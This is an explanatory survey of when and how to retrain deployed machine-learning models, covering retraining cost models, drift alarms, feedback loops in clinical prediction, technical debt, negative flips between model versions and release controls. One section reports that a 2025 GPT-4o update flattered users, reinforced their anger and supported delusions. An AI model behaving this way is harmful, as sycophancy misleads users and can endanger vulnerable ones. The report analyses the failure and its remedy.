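Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors over a fixed number of periods, T:

total cost = eN × (αr + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T), with α = c/(eN)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, r is the number of retrainings and p_t is the error rate in period t. The ratio α compares the cost of one retraining with the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

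Suppose a company makes 100,000 predictions a month, each error costs $1 and each retraining costs $20,000, so α is 0.2. The error rate is 5% in a new model's first month and rises by one percentage point a month. If retraining always restores the 5%, the costs over a year with evenly spaced retrainings are:

| Retrainings | Monthly error rates | Cost of errors | Cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
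| 0 | 5% to 16% | $126,000 | $0 | $126,000 |
| 1 | 5% to 10%, twice | $90,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 8%, three times | $78,000 | $40,000 | $118,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 7%, four times | $72,000 | $60,000 | $132,000 |

One retraining is best when the company does it after six months. Retraining after three or nine months instead raises the total to $119,000, which is more than the total with two well-timed retrainings.

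When errors rise steadily by g per period, the best interval between updates is roughly √(2α/g) periods, which here is √40, or 6.3 months. If retraining cost a quarter as much, the best interval would be about half as long. The cost c should include checking the new model as well as training it, since an update can do harm. For an agent, correcting a document it looks up may cost far less than retraining its model, so a team can do it much more often.

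Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart. In the example, L is 0.01 and the limit is 12 − √20, or about 7.5, so it rules out only eight or more retrainings, although the best number is one. The proof seems to support a limit that is higher by one. The formula would rule out retraining altogether only if it cost more than $121,000, but in this example no retraining is worthwhile above $36,000.

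The limit is loose because the proof overestimates the benefit of retraining, which depends on how many months of ageing the retraining removes and how many months remain. Retraining after six months removes six months of ageing for the remaining six, which saves 6 × 6 × $1,000 = $36,000. In the proof, both numbers can be 12, which gives a saving of $144,000. The limit was less loose on one of the paper's synthetic datasets, where it ruled out retraining once α exceeded 0.96, while the best schedule stopped retraining once α reached about 0.5.

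### Forecasting the error rate

In practice, nobody knows the future error rates in the table. Regol and colleagues forecast them, including those of models that do not exist yet:

1. Test each past model on all the later data available. In their experiments, this gave 21 error rates to learn from.
2. Fit a simple linear model that predicts an error rate from when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
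3. Turn each prediction into a range of likely error rates, since 21 examples leave a lot of uncertainty.
4. Work out the range of total costs over the remaining periods if the company retrains now, and again if it keeps the current model.
5. Compare the 95th percentiles of these two ranges, meaning the cost in a bad case, and retrain if that is lower.
6. Add the newest results and repeat the calculation in the next period.

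Tests of the method used seven datasets, with eight decisions in each trial. The table gives the total cost summed over a range of α values, so lower is better. The last column is for the best possible schedule, which requires knowing all the error rates beforehand.

| Dataset | Forecasting method | Best alternative | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.422 |
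| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
| Synthetic, inputs change | 0.3829 | 0.3841 | 0.3724 |
| Synthetic, right answers change | 0.0668 | 0.0726 | 0.0627 |

The forecasting method was best on six of the seven datasets. On flight delays it lost narrowly to CARA, an earlier method that also weighs costs, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the results when it says the method consistently beats the alternatives. Several of the wins are tiny. The largest, on wildlife photographs, comes from only three trials, but the models for that dataset are the most expensive to train, so a good decision about when to update them is worth the most.

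The method needs a rough value for α. On the one dataset where the researchers tested inaccurate values, costs rose by more than 1% only when the value was far off. On the game reviews, when retraining cost little, the method chose about the right number of retrainings but timed them poorly.

### Why drift alarms retrain too often

A drift alarm tests whether something has changed, not whether retraining is worth the cost. With enough data, it will detect a change that raises the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. In the example above, that change costs $100 a month, which is too little to justify spending $20,000 to reverse it.

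In Regol and colleagues' results on electricity prices, ADWIN, a widely used drift alarm, triggered about one retraining in eight periods whether the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1) or high (α = 0.9). The best schedule retrained between five and six times at the low cost and never at the high one. ADWIN's total cost was 28% above the minimum at the low retraining cost, because it retrained too rarely, and 22% above at the high one, because it retrained too often. The forecasting method came within 16% of the minimum at the low cost and almost matched it at the high one. A team can make an alarm less sensitive, but a significance level has no fixed relation to dollars, so it is hard to know which setting suits a given retraining cost.

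When the number of retrainings is limited, even a simple schedule can work better than retraining in response to an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows the accuracy after conditions changed in a synthetic task.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
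| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate threshold used 66–77% of its allowed retrainings in response to random fluctuations, before anything had changed. When new models took a long time to deploy, its accuracy after a sudden change was higher, at 71.7% instead of 49.3%, because the delay stopped it from using up its retrainings early. The drift alarm often missed gradual changes altogether. Retraining on a schedule appeared to do worse under recurring change, but the difference could be due to chance.

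The design favoured the schedule somewhat. The change always came halfway through, so a policy that spread its retrainings evenly always had about half of them left. The thresholds had also been set to limit false alarms and detect changes quickly, without regard to cost. Dasari used a simple linear classifier and assumed that the right answer arrived immediately after each prediction. Under those conditions, a model that adjusted itself slightly after every case did so well that no retraining policy made a practical difference. A hospital that waits weeks for a diagnosis cannot update its model this way.

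A well-chosen drift detector can still save energy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used to maintain three models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. Compared with a fixed schedule, the best detector for each model cut energy use by about 7%, 10% and 40% without loss of accuracy. But on the Google data, two over-sensitive detectors used more energy than daily retraining, and on the Alibaba data, one detector never triggered a retraining that the model needed. A team should therefore test any detector on past data before relying on it. Dasari suggests combining a minimum schedule with extra retrainings after alarms, which seems sensible, but that study did not test it.

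### Retraining as approximate Bayesian inference

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and updates that distribution after every observation, so in principle it never goes out of date. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) treats ordinary retraining as a practical approximation to this process. The deployed model stays fixed between retrainings, and Katz calls the gap between it and a continuously updated model "learning debt".

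Few companies can calculate this gap exactly, but they can estimate it with a shadow model, a small model that they refit often on recent data. If the shadow model is clearly more accurate than the deployed one, conditions have changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the cause is more likely a fault in the features, labels or software, which retraining would not fix.

Changes in the inputs may reveal the debt before any outcomes are known. Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, gives the example of a model based on 60% of bookings coming in at least 30 days ahead. If customers start booking later and that share falls to 40%, the model will use 400 early bookings to forecast a total of 667 when the true figure is 1,000. The distribution of booking times shows the change weeks before the final totals do.

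Katz's rule is to retrain when

probability of a real change > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

Suppose retraining costs $1,000 and an outdated model loses a company $500 a day. If the company is certain that conditions have changed, retraining pays when the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If the probability of a change is only 50%, the expected loss is $250 a day, so retraining pays only when that period would be longer than four days.

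A formal follow-up, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), replaces the right-hand side with c_churn/(c_churn + c_wait). Here c_churn is the loss from retraining needlessly, and c_wait is the *extra* loss from waiting when retraining was the right choice. The two rules agree if the costs are counted consistently. With a retraining cost of $1,000 and a $5,000 loss from an outdated model, the first threshold is 1,000/5,000 = 20%. Waiting saves the $1,000 retraining cost, so c_wait is $4,000 and the second threshold is also 20%. A company that used $5,000 as c_wait would get 17% and retrain slightly too readily.

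The follow-up tests the idea in a simulation with a model simple enough for its learning debt to be calculated exactly. A threshold on that debt, adjusted for the model's age, had lower costs than the best fixed schedule in all 72 scenarios with changing conditions, by about 32% on average. The adjustment is necessary because the shadow model keeps learning, and the gap keeps growing, even when nothing changes. The threshold had lower costs than a tuned CUSUM alarm in 58 scenarios, but by only 2.5% on average, and in only 26 when retraining was very cheap. Two other, more elaborate versions, which forecast the loss from waiting, had higher costs than CUSUM in nearly every scenario.

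Dasari's schedule beat the alarms, but in Katz's simulation a tuned alarm did much better than a schedule. The most likely reason for the difference is that Katz tuned every policy to the costs and did not cap the number of retrainings. So far, learning debt seems to have only a small practical advantage over an ordinary alarm tuned the same way.

Katz acknowledges several limits. The approach adds little for systems that already update almost continuously, or where retraining is the only way to find out whether a model is outdated. It also needs enough history to establish what is normal. If a company cannot agree on what a bad forecast costs, the formula can clarify the disagreement but not settle it. The simulation used artificial data, and a complete shadow model would be much harder to maintain for a large system. The rule also looks only one period ahead, whereas Regol and colleagues'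 method covers the whole remaining horizon.

### When a model changes its own training data

All these policies rely on new records to evaluate the current model and train the next one. But when people act on a model's predictions and change the outcomes, the next model learns from the changed records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such feedback loops are common in medical diagnosis and product recommendations but rarer in weather forecasting, where predicting rain does not affect whether it rains. Saria and Subbaswamy's example is predictive policing. If a model's predictions lead police to patrol one neighbourhood more, the police will record more crime there, and the next model may lead them to patrol it even more.

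In medicine, the loop can have the opposite effect and remove a useful warning. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with the same combination of symptoms, and 400 of them would go into septic shock without early treatment. The first model correctly puts their risk at 40% and raises an alert for each patient. Early treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases, so only 100 patients go into shock, and the 300 successful warnings look like false alarms in the records.

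The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, and the new version estimates the risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, alerts for these patients stop, doctors no longer treat them early, and 400 go into shock the following year. When the hospital retrains the model on the records from that following year, the alerts resume.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining on the latest records can oscillate in this way forever. The score may instead settle at a value that matches the risk remaining after the treatment it prompts. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score, so that treatment prevents 60% of cases at a score of 40% and 30% at a score of 20%. Yearly retraining then gives scores of 40%, 16%, 30% and 22%, gradually approaching 25%. At 25%, treatment prevents 37.5%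 of cases, which leaves a risk of 25%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but 250 patients a year go into shock, compared with 160 in its first year.

A team that retrains when measured accuracy falls could therefore replace a model because the model works. Stable accuracy can also hide harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out. If a model predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment that would have helped, the patients do badly and the prediction looks right.

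Feedback from one model can also affect another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation based on data from two hospital systems. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A model for deaths built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These losses depend on the simulation's assumptions about how often doctors follow the models and how well treatment works, so a particular hospital's losses could be quite different.

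Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that updates can also amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it. For instance, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis from the model and enter it in the patient's record, and the next version would then be trained on it as a correct label.

### Breaking the loop

One partial remedy is to retrain on all past records instead of only the newest. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research that found this more robust to feedback. In the sepsis example, combining the first year of alerts with an equal number of records from before the model gives an estimated risk of 25%, so the alerts continue. But each further year of successful treatment lowers the estimate, to 20% and then 17.5%, and the alerts stop after the third retraining instead of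 the first. Old records also become outdated for other reasons. For the data-centre models, which did not have this kind of feedback, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend training on recent data only, which used up to 25% less energy with almost no loss of accuracy.

A more direct remedy is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. Developers can train the next version on these patients' records, which show what happens without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs up-to-date data of this kind. It gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a heart risk score. A replacement trained on ordinary records would estimate patients' risk after their doctors had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it.

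Patients in the hold-out set, however, lose the benefit of the model. In the sepsis example, estimating the 40% risk to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 patients. Without alerts, about 148 of them would go into shock, compared with about 37 with alerts, so about 111 patients would have a preventable emergency. Few hospitals could justify that for a model known to work this well. A hold-out set is easier to defend before anyone knows whether a model helps, or where an error costs only a few dollars.

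Liley and colleagues also suggest more complex modelling, which would require the hospital to record which scores doctors saw and what they did next. Developers could then try to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. This puts nobody at extra risk. However, like Ansari and colleagues' correction for prevented outcomes, it can fail if the records are incomplete, and doctors often act on things they notice at the bedside but don't record.

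## What an update can break and how changes are controlled

Retraining can make a model fail on cases that the old version handled, and other software may depend on outputs that the update has changed. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model therefore has to check the model and everything connected to it.

### Technical debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the long-term cost of moving quickly in software engineering. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues applied it to machine-learning systems in a 2014 Google workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. Sculley, Holt and colleagues published a longer version in 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that these systems are quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, partly because learning may account for only 5% of the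 code in a mature system, with most of the rest moving data in and out.

The first kind of debt Sculley and colleagues describe is entanglement. Training sets the weight of each input based on all the others, so changing one input can change how the model uses the rest. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even a correction can do damage. Suppose a hospital's thermometers read half a degree too high, and its sepsis model has learned to treat readings above 38.5 °C as a warning. Once a technician recalibrates the thermometers, a patient at 38.2 °C no longer reads 38.7 °C, and the model no longer treats the reading as a warning. Engineers can keep feeding the model a frozen copy of the old signal until they retrain it, but then they have two versions of the signal to maintain.

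Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Colyer's *Machine Learning* (2016), a summary of the workshop paper, gives the example of a model that predicts how many readers will click on a headline. Another team's software uses these predictions to set the size of the headline. Larger headlines attract more clicks, which raises the predictions and makes the headlines larger still. When the model's owners improve it, they might also change the headline sizes without knowing it.

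Data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies, because compilers can list which code relies on which but few tools do this for data. Suppose a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The regression tests pass because no other program uses the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model with each input removed in turn and dropping the inputs that add little.

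An update can also invalidate a hand-set decision threshold. If a retrained sepsis model ranks patients better but gives them all lower scores, a fixed alert threshold will miss patients the old version caught. Teams can avoid this by choosing the threshold again on held-out data after each retraining.

### What maintainers admit to

Sculley and colleagues drew on experience at Google rather than measurements. Later researchers counted the code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects built around language models with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary software projects. An automatic detector classed 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects as such admissions,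 compared with 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the ordinary ones.

These percentages are probably too high, because 44% of the language-model comments that the researchers checked by hand were not about debt. Programmers eventually removed about half of all the flagged comments in the language-model projects, but removed the first one in a file only 4.2% of the time. Early shortcuts seem to become part of the code's structure. The researchers also identified what they call model dependency debt, where code stays provisional until an outside library changes, so its maintainers cannot fix it on their own schedule.

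Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, compiled 30 causes of this debt and judged 24 highly relevant. They single out shortcuts in preparing data, such as quick patches for missing values.

In language-model software, *PromptDebt* (2025) found that the most common specific kind of admitted debt concerns prompts. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes this debt as prompts without owners or tests, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and wording that works only with one version of a model. Because prompts are in plain English, a programmer can understand "do not apologize" without knowing which failure it once fixed or whether deleting it would bring that failure back. Most of this debt never appears in a comment, so counts of admitted debt miss it.

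### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 test cases rises from 80% to 85%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 110 cases and broke 60. The negative flip rate is

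P(new version wrong | old version right) = 60/800 = 7.5%

Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives 6%, so a reader has to check which definition a study uses.

The two accuracy figures alone don't determine the flip rate. With the same 80% and 85%, it could be anywhere from zero, if the update broke nothing, to 18.75%, if all 150 of the new version's errors were on cases that used to work. If the two versions' errors were independent, the rate would be 15%.

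A new failure can do more harm than an existing one, because people learn where a system is reliable and stop checking it there. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that replacing a model with a more accurate one could make a person and the system perform worse together if the new model made errors where the person had learned to trust the old one.

### Six updates of open models

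*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in six updates of freely downloadable language models, nearly all with seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows the five updates between comparable versions. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new one got wrong.

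| Update | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +7.5; 5.2% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +1.8; 55.2% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +19.6; 6.1% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +32.0; 17.7% | +15.0; 12.9% |

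The Mistral update failed to solve 248 of the 449 mathematics test problems that the old version had solved, even though it looks like a small improvement on the test overall.

Some flips happen by chance, not because a model has lost an ability. Sheng and Lu ran each version only once per question. If a question is a toss-up for both versions, about half of the old version's correct answers will become wrong by chance. On GPQA, a harder test with four options per question, the old versions scored only 28% to 33%, little better than guessing. The new versions got 29% to 47% of those correct answers wrong, but many of them were probably lucky guesses. Running each version several times would help separate chance from real losses.

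The main aim of the study was to find a warning sign for flips that a company could compute as each answer appears. The obvious candidate is the new model's confidence. Another is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Likelihood drift and a related comparison of the two models' word choices helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but no signal was best for every task or every update. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

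Confidence also looks more useful in tests than it would be in practice. On general-knowledge questions that the old version had answered correctly, it separated flips from preserved answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But a company doesn't know which live questions the old version would get right, and on all questions together the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

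Sheng and Lu then tried sending the 10% of cases with the highest risk scores back to the old model. In the best of three trials, on a small programming test for the Gemma update, this recovered 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two trials, a comparison between versions caught 27% and 31% of the flips, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one and did not change in the other, because the old model also got some of the returned cases wrong. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, and a company would have to keep both models running, so for now the method is a research idea and not much of a safeguard.

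### Judges and search tools

An update to one component can break a system whose other parts stay the same. Search engineers increasingly use language models to grade how well a passage answers a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading prompts fixed, swapped in successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and found no consistent improvement. With UMBRELA, a prompt that asks for a grade from 0 to 3, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on about 58% of query-passage pairs, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so on about 37%.

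Yu and colleagues say that the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements. That cannot be right, because GPT-4o Mini was correct on 58% of pairs, and losing 28% of those would leave GPT-5 Mini with at least 42%, which is more than it scored. The figure fits if it is a share of all pairs, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. Smaller updates did less damage, and going from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost correct judgements on only 2.3% of all pairs.

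The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. EXAM, which grades each passage against a list of questions, lost 11.5% of pairs in the same GPT update, while its overall accuracy rose slightly on one dataset and by six points on the other. But other updates were worse with EXAM. The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash lost 4.8% of pairs with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. In about 18% of the EXAM failures in the Gemini Flash family, the new version reasoned correctly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the failures, including some of its own, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

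They also warn against going back to an older, cheaper model. Doing so breaks whatever the newer version had fixed. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of pairs, while downgrading lost 21.8%. The difference of about 15 points is simply the newer model's gain in accuracy, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) tested the effect of replacing a retriever, the search tool that finds documents for a language model to read. They replaced BM25, which matches words, with three neural retrievers. On 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions collection, BM25 put a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600, and the best replacement, E5, did so for 2,959. Switching to E5 fixed 1,422 questions but broke 63 that had worked with BM25, or 3.9% of BM25's successes. When only the first result counted, the three replacements lost between 8.6% and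 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the retriever and the collection.

Small changes to BM25's own settings broke only 20 and 23 of the 1,600, so the flips come mainly from replacing the method. Losing a passage does not always mean losing the answer, because another passage may contain the same fact.

Merging the old and new rankings into one list of ten prevented many of these losses. For BGE, another of the replacements, it cut the number of broken questions on Natural Questions from 97 to 23. But it also cut the number of fixed questions from 1,274 to 896, so about five improvements were lost for each failure prevented. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if breaking a question that used to work does more than five times as much harm as leaving an old failure in place. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, alternating between the two rankings reduced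 the losses and increased the net gain for all three tools.

### Forgetting

A model forgets when training on new material changes parameters that its older abilities depend on. For example, a very simple model might predict the same length of stay for every patient, having learned 5 days from one hospital's average. If developers then train it only on data from a second hospital, where the average is 8 days, it will predict 8 everywhere, which is 3 days too high on average at the first hospital. Large networks have far more room to store both answers, but ordinary training does not require them to keep the old one.

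Developers have several ways to limit forgetting:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. With equal amounts from both hospitals, the model above predicts 6.5 days.
- A penalty discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Minimising (w − 8)² + λ(w − 5)² gives a prediction w of 6.5 days with λ = 1 and 7.4 days with λ = 0.25.
- Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on cases that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues introduced this for images in 2021 as positive-congruent training.
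- Weight interpolation averages the two sets of parameters, θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new. Setting α to 1 gives the new model, and a smaller α keeps more of the old one.

Each method has a setting that balances new learning against keeping old behaviour. At 6.5 days, the simple model is wrong at both hospitals. The trade-off may be smaller on real tasks. Schumann and colleagues (2024), cited by Irankhah and Arif, proposed interpolation to reduce flips while keeping the new version's gains. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for language models, called a compatibility adapter, and reported up to 40% fewer negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2.

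In the earlier example, suppose such a method halves the broken cases from 60 to 30 but also reduces the fixed cases from 110 to 75. Accuracy would then be 84.5% instead of 85%. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy to have fewer broken cases, but a company choosing a model from a league table probably would not.

Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 studies that disagree about how well the size of the change in a model's outputs predicts how much the model will forget. One found the relationship strong and consistent, and the other found it of limited value for prediction.

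### Faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints, including that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

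OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an example of entanglement, changes that had each looked beneficial separately combined to weaken the signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have confirmed this, and it released the update anyway. After complaints over the weekend, it first changed the model's instructions and then, on 28 April, began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems could block a release even when other measurements look good. Willison (2025),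 in *2nd May 2025*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage and noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates.

Anthropic has published two comparable accounts, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). The second covers Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and related products.

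| What changed | Effect | Introduced | Reversal or repair began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers; 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug | The most likely word sometimes dropped out | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
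| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Faster but weaker answers | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| A new instruction told the agent to be brief | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

None of these changes touched the model's parameters. A company that retests only when it releases a new model would have missed all six.

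Anthropic's own tests in 2025 did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers eventually found the faults by investigating user reports, then corrected the routing and undid the other two changes.

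The 2026 bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and it passed code review and automated tests. The instruction to be brief had gone through weeks of testing without a visible problem. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests and removed parts of the instructions one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop.

Both companies learned of their faults mainly from user complaints. Rollback began after three days for the flattery and after thirty for the routing error. Users can easily recognise flattery in one conversation, but a fault that initially affected less than 1% of requests looks to each of them like ordinary bad luck.

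### Customers who do not control the model

A company that rents a model over the internet does not decide when the model changes. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The code may have been no worse, but a customer's software that ran the output directly would have failed. To the provider, nearly every customer is an undeclared consumer, meaning one whose software depends on the model's output in ways the provider does not know about.

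Providers usually let customers choose a dated version of a model that is supposed to stay the same. This protects against a planned change of model, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's three faults of 2025, which were in the software that runs the model. Dated versions also expire, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. When paying users protested, OpenAI restored it for them within days.

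When a provider retires a model version, customers who use it have to update. Yu and colleagues conclude that customers have to validate their prompts again with every new version, even within one model family. If a company has 40 prompts and each needs two days of testing and rewording, one retirement creates 80 working days of work. With a notice period of 60 days, one person cannot finish in time. A customer can reduce the work by keeping a graded set of real cases for each prompt, ready to run on the next version.

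### Controlling a release

Engineers rarely rely on one check before a change, because each catches different faults.

Versioned configuration means recording the exact combination of model, prompt, tools, thresholds and data behind every output. A team needs this record to identify what changed when complaints begin and to restore the previous configuration. Sculley and colleagues give examples of data problems the record must account for, such as an input that was logged wrongly from 14 to 17 September and another that does not exist before 7 October. They want engineers to be able to write each configuration as a small change to the last one, see the difference easily, and have a colleague review it like code.

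In **regression tests**, the team runs the old and new versions on the same cases and counts how many go from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. The team may allow no new failures on the most serious cases. By the zero-failure formula, if the new version passes all 299 randomly chosen serious cases that the old one handled, the team can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of all such cases. The tests have to cover behaviour as well as accuracy. For example, OpenAI had many tests in April 2025, but none for flattery.

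In **shadow running**, the new version receives live inputs, but only the old version's outputs take effect. If the two give the same answer in 8,200 of 10,000 cases, experts need to examine only the other 1,800 to find every flip, since a flip cannot occur where the answers match. They would still have to sample the matching answers to find errors that both versions make. A shadow run cannot show how people would react to the new version, or what would happen after an agent took an action such as issuing a refund.

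In a **staged release**, the new version goes to 1% of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and an update causes a serious failure in one of every 2,000. A full release would cause about 500 failures on the first day. A 1% release would cause about 5, with a 99% chance of at least one, and one is enough to reveal the problem if somebody recognises it. Subtle faults need more data. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000 graded cases from each version. Sculley and colleagues also suggest limiting how many actions of one kind a system may take and triggering an alarm at the limit. A staged release catches only the problems that the team measures, and measuring user approval can miss some, as it did when OpenAI's trial users liked its update.

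**Rollback.** Returning to the old version is quick only if the team has kept everything it needs, including its prompts, thresholds and data formats. In the 1,000-case example, rollback repairs the 60 broken cases but breaks the 110 fixed ones, so it makes sense when the 60 are more serious. Rollback also doesn't undo actions the new version has already taken, such as deleting customer records or saving false notes in an agent's memory.

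### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally must file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wants to retrain its model every few months could therefore have to keep an outdated version in use while waiting for permission. In December 2022 Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve such changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

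A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, specifies how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and what results the version has to achieve. In the third, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. If a new version stays within the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without another submission. If it fails the tests, the maker keeps the old version. A change outside the plan, such as a new use for the device, goes through the normal process.

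For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new records with the same inputs. It might require an overall AUC of at least 0.80 and allow the AUC to fall by no more than 0.02 at any test hospital. A new version could meet both conditions and still miss many septic patients whom its predecessor identified. A sensible plan would also limit these negative flips and include instructions for rollback.

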